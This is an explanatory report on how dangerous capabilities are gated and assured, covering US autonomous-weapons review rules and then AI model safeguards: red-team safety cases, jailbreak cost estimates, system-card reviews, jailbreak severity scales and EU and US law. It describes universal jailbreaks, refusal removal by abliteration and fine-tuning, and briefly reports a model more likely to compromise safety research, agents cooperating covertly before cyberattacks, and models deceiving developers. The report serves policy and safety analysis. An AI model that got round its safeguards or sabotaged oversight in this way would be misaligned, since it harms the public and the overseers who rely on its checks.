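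A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, even if its crew normally leaves the autonomous mode off. That is a strict rule for a dormant capability, because the maker can't avoid review by shipping the mode switched off. But the directive exempts four groups from senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects as targets;
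- supervised weapons that defend remotely operated or autonomous vehicles, again against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

The US military would need senior approval to acquire a turret like the Super aEgis II, whose automatic mode can fire on people, even if it planned to keep that mode off. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Such systems are exempt because they must act quickly, not because they were found to rarely make mistakes. They still need testing and legal review.

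### When a new mode needs a new review

Adding an autonomous mode to a weapon that had none requires review by senior officials unless an exemption applies. A weapon that has already passed needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Selecting an approved mode does not count as a change, so a commander can switch from supervised to autonomous operation without a new review as long as the use stays within the approval.

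Smaller software changes may still need new tests. The directive requires testers to look for new operating states and for changes in how the weapon moves between states. Suppose a drone can be waiting for approval, attacking or returning, and it returns if it loses its radio link while waiting. An update then makes it attack instead. This adds no new state, but it changes how the drone moves between states, so the drone attacks without approval if an enemy jams the link while it is waiting.

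The directive says such a change "may require" a new operational test of the whole weapon, as the Pentagon's testing office directs. The Congressional Research Service describes the rule more strictly, as requiring new testing after any change to a system's operating state. In practice, retesting depends largely on whether officials notice the change and how serious they think it is.

Outsiders learn little about these decisions. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Inspectors would also struggle to tell from the hardware which mode a crew will use.

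The directive requires makers to design protection against tampering by outsiders. It also forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that exceed its exemption without specific approval.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cites the rapid development of AI as the reason. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing.

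The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from secretly weakening a military model, but it could also prevent a supplier from closing a dangerous gate after delivery unless the government agreed.

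Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected a week later in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) argued that a hurried revision could weaken testing and human judgement, and cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would stop American forces from using its bases or airspace. He asked how the new directive would prevent this, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory.

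Gallego had asked for answers by 26 June. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, reports that he had heard nothing when he spoke to the site the week after sending the letter. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That assurance goes further than the 2023 directive, which allows the department to approve fully autonomous weapons.

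Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the directive was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The Patriot losses showed that testing is still necessary, even though armies have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own troops. Horowitz also thought Congress could help by putting the human role in decisions about force into law.

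The rewrite could also change which weapons need review. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) supports updating the directive's definitions but not replacing them. If the new version no longer counted a weapon as autonomous when its autonomous mode was switched off, makers could avoid senior review by shipping the mode disabled.

No public version of the Pentagon's revision was known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new drone warfare headquarters, due to begin operating by October 2027, but does not mention a revised directive. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the new version without publishing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress, but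 not the public, about any change within 30 days.

### What Congress learns about waivers

The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review if there is an urgent military need. As written, this waiver does not remove the separate requirements for testing and legal review.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* gives the defence secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of each waiver in writing, with the reason for it, the weapon it covers and how long the waiver should last. The notice has to be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The law also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by issuing the rules under a new number.

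The notice comes after the decision, so the military could use a weapon for up to a month before Congress hears about the waiver. The Pentagon could also send fewer notices by narrowing the review requirement, because only weapons that require review need a waiver. Congress would then have to rely on the notice of the change to the directive and on a separate annual report about lethal autonomous weapons, which the law requires through 2029.

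In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would make the existing review process harder to remove by writing it into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and would set up a database of failures and near misses. It gives the Pentagon's testing office the job of confirming that the weapons work as expected. But the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make the job difficult.

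### The three sets of rules compared

| | Aircraft: DO-178C | Cars: UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Weapons: Article 36 and Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The maker, then the aviation regulator | The maker, then an approval authority | The government that wants the weapon |
| Before or after sale? | Before use, and again after changes | Before sale, with monitoring and yearly reports afterwards | Before use; the directive also requires monitoring afterwards |
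| Is deliberate bypass in scope? | No; a separate security standard covers it | Yes for the maker's defences; national law deals with owners | The directive requires protection against outsiders, but restrains commanders mainly by orders; Article 36 does not require a review of every misuse |
| Does anyone recheck later changes? | Yes, as far as an analysis of the change requires | Yes for the maker's updates; an owner's changes may go unnoticed | Often, but selecting an approved mode triggers no new review |

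## What assurance exists for gated AI models?

A supplier of aircraft software can identify a disabled function and test the mechanism that keeps it off. AI developers have no equivalent standard, and nobody can identify exactly which weights hold a dangerous ability. The evidence that a guarded model is safe to release therefore comes mostly from people who try to break its safeguards. Someone then has to infer the chance of real harm from their results.

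### What a safety case has to show

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds that address misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model cannot do the harm. A red-teamed case is an argument that the model can do the harm but its safeguards make the ability too hard to reach. A **red team** is a group that attacks a system on its developer's behalf.

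A safety case based on red-teaming has to define the harm and the attacker, estimate how much effort the attacker would need, and show that the developer would notice a failing safeguard and respond in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through all of this for an imaginary hosted assistant. Its attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

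1. Experts write a set of requests that represent the help a novice would need.
2. A paid red team tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how long each one takes. Testers keep their accounts when they would have been banned, but the developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get past the identity checks.
3. A mathematical model turns these times into an estimate of yearly harm. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below a fixed limit.
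4. The red team keeps attacking after release. If the estimate rises towards the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

Step 3 assumes that safeguards work by costing attackers time. Suppose novices make *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*. If *f*(*t*) describes how much time they are willing to spend and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, the expected yearly harm is

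*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* with the guarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

Clymer and colleagues leave most of these inputs to experts, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 50 novices attempt an attack each year, and each needs 90 answers from the assistant to have a 20% chance of success. At three answers a day, that takes 30 days without safeguards. If 40% of novices would persist that long, four succeed each year (50 × 0.4 × 0.2). If safeguards add a day's work to every answer, the attempt takes 120 days. Suppose only 5% persist that long. Successes then fall to 0.5 a year. If 0.1 attacks a year would have succeeded without any assistant, the guarded assistant adds 0.4 successful attacks a year.

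### One month to respond

A universal jailbreak could remove those extra days all at once. The harm would rise after a delay, because each novice would still need weeks to finish. In a simulation with example inputs, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk crossed the limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore have to notice the jailbreak within two months to fix it in time.

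The three months depend on the harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would fail if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats an open problem. This gap is serious for hacking, because GLM-5.3 took only a day to find and combine several browser flaws.

The estimate is also sensitive to guesses that no red team can check. If 10% rather than 5% of the novices in the invented example would persist for 120 days, the assistant adds 0.9 attacks a year instead of 0.4. Google DeepMind's document similarly says that red teams can measure how hard an ability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

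Red-team results can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that successful attackers in one contest mostly exploited the rules for grading answers, which were easier to beat than the safeguards. Attackers were also paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to seek a more detailed one. Google DeepMind suggests compensating for a red team's limited time by telling it exactly how the safeguards work, or by loosening them during the test.

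The developer of an open-weight model cannot make this kind of case. It can't ban accounts, patch downloaded copies or restrict access, so step 4 is impossible. It has to argue inability instead, even for versions of the model that someone has tampered with, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss.

### Who does the testing?

| Tester | Access | Who publishes the results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including the model without its safeguards | The developer, which chooses what to include |
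| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Hosted models by agreement, sometimes before release; any open-weight model | Anthropic, for Fable 5; the institute, for open models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Hosted models by agreement; any open-weight model | Anthropic, for Fable 5; the centre, for GLM-5.2 |
| Private evaluators | Guarded models, sometimes early if the developer hires them | The developer, if it hired them; otherwise the evaluator |

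So government testers have said more in their own words about open models than about the strongest hosted one. They can download an open model freely, but they need a developer's cooperation to test a hosted model before its release. In June, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and offered staff and computing power to help with the tests. It did not promise that the government's findings would be public.

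Some private evaluators publish their own comparisons. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. It put the cost of jailbreaking the strongest at over $14,000. A dollar cost is useful because a safety case can use it directly as a measure of the attacker's effort.

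Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons requests, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone making 20 would succeed at least once about 69% of the time against the Google model and 25% against the OpenAI one. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, but it keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat its tests exactly.

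*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from the data company Scale AI, which sent models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two stayed under 1%. The open-weight model was tested as released, before anyone had removed its refusals.

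A model could do well on such a test by refusing everything. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreaking techniques.

### Can anyone check a system card?

A developer's system card is often the only detailed evidence about a hosted model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools or on very large computing budgets, and others on versions of the model that customers cannot use.

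Simula also found that the card reported bad results under reassuring headlines. In a UK AISI test included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. It was also worse at resisting instructions hidden in files and web pages, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula calls this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

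Simula reviewed documents and did not test the models, so its findings show that the card is hard to check, not that its figures are wrong. Simula found the unfavourable results because Anthropic had published them. It saw similar problems in the other companies' cards, and thought Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors'.

A card can also report a test accurately without explaining how the result bears on the model's danger. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), a reviewer complained that the reasoning linking a test to a risk was "usually absent". A safety case is supposed to supply that reasoning. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said that companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test and restrict dangerous models, had "weak teeth". Some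 lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

Government testers have not always been open either. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted in *HELM Safety* that the UK institute had published results for five language models without naming them. The institute has since named the models in its published comparisons, so that criticism is partly out of date.

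### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* identifies the scale's model as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies already use to rate software flaws.

The draft that Anthropic published in July scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

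- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The developer may raise the level, for instance if no quick fix is available, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

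Suppose a tester spends months finding a way to make a guarded model write attacks on several kinds of browser flaw, and tells only the developer. If every criterion runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, the method might score as follows.

| Criterion | When the tester reports it | After somebody posts an automated version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3: speeds up experts, but some attacks fail | 3 |
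| Breadth | 2: several kinds of flaw, one kind of program | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1: needs skilled prompting and many retries | 4: runs by itself |
| Discoverability | 0: months of work, and confidential | 4: public |
| Total out of 16 | 6 | 13 |

If a freely available model could later write the same attacks, the capability gain would fall to zero and the jailbreak to CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that exposed the flaw in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. IT Brief New Zealand also noted this shifting baseline.

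The shifting baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But each capable open-weight release also lowers the rated severity of jailbreaks in every hosted model, even though the total danger has gone up.

The newest proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026). It appears to develop the July draft, because these criteria match three of that draft's four.

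### Would developers grade their own failures?

The companies that wrote these scales also sell the models the scales would grade. A low score protects a product from delay or a government order, and the developer usually has the best access to the evidence. The rule against lowering a score helps only after somebody has chosen the four numbers. Capability gain leaves the most room for argument because it depends on which other tools the developer counts as widely available.

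The June dispute over Fable 5 was largely about that comparison. Anthropic's tests implied almost no capability gain, but the government acted as if the gain were much larger. A shared scale would have shown which score they disagreed about, but not who was right.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object more broadly that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Companies can dispute how serious a report is, decide when to fix the problem, and offer the researcher no guarantees. Gleave has an interest in better terms because he runs FAR.AI, whose work includes finding jailbreaks. The complaint is still fair, since ordinary software security has had established ways to report flaws for decades.

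An outside body could remove much of the conflict of interest by scoring serious jailbreaks itself. CAISI and AISI already test hosted and open models, so they could run the same technique against several models and measure the capability gain directly. They would need developers' permission to test unguarded versions, and enough staff to respond within days.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to document new models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August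 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not say how strong a safeguard must be. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to make safeguards robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But the code gives no number for "robust enough", and a company that does not sign can show in other ways that it obeys the Act.

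Free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless they pose systemic risk. The most capable open-weight models therefore have the same duties as hosted ones, although their providers cannot repair a downloaded copy after an incident. Open models can also reduce what hosted developers have to do. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) exempts a model from certain protections against weight theft if it is less capable than one anybody can download.

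Somebody who fine-tunes a model can become a provider too. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸, almost a million times less, and abliteration takes less still. Because removing refusals takes so little computing, the test misses the change that matters most for safeguards. A person who strips a model's refusals and publishes the result would normally take on no provider's duties.

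### American orders, voluntary tests and state laws

The United States has no general federal requirement to prove that a model's safeguards work. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what passing it means or how it treats open weights. Because the framework is for American models, it does not cover a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.3,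 though CAISI can still download and test it.

The government can nevertheless stop a release, as it did with Fable 5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls this the first such use of export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs an export licence. The department published neither the order nor its reasons, so other developers could not tell how serious a jailbreak must be to prompt the same response. An export order would also do little about an open-weight model, because people abroad would already have copies.

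State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. An outsider who disproves a claim in a system card therefore has an authority to report it to, which Simula's reviewers in Norway lacked.

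SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The definition covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak alone does not count, so a company could learn of a universal jailbreak and have no duty under this law to report it to the state until somebody used it to cause a catastrophe.

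New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Neither law exempts open-weight models, so developers of those models must publish the same plans and reports as developers of hosted models.
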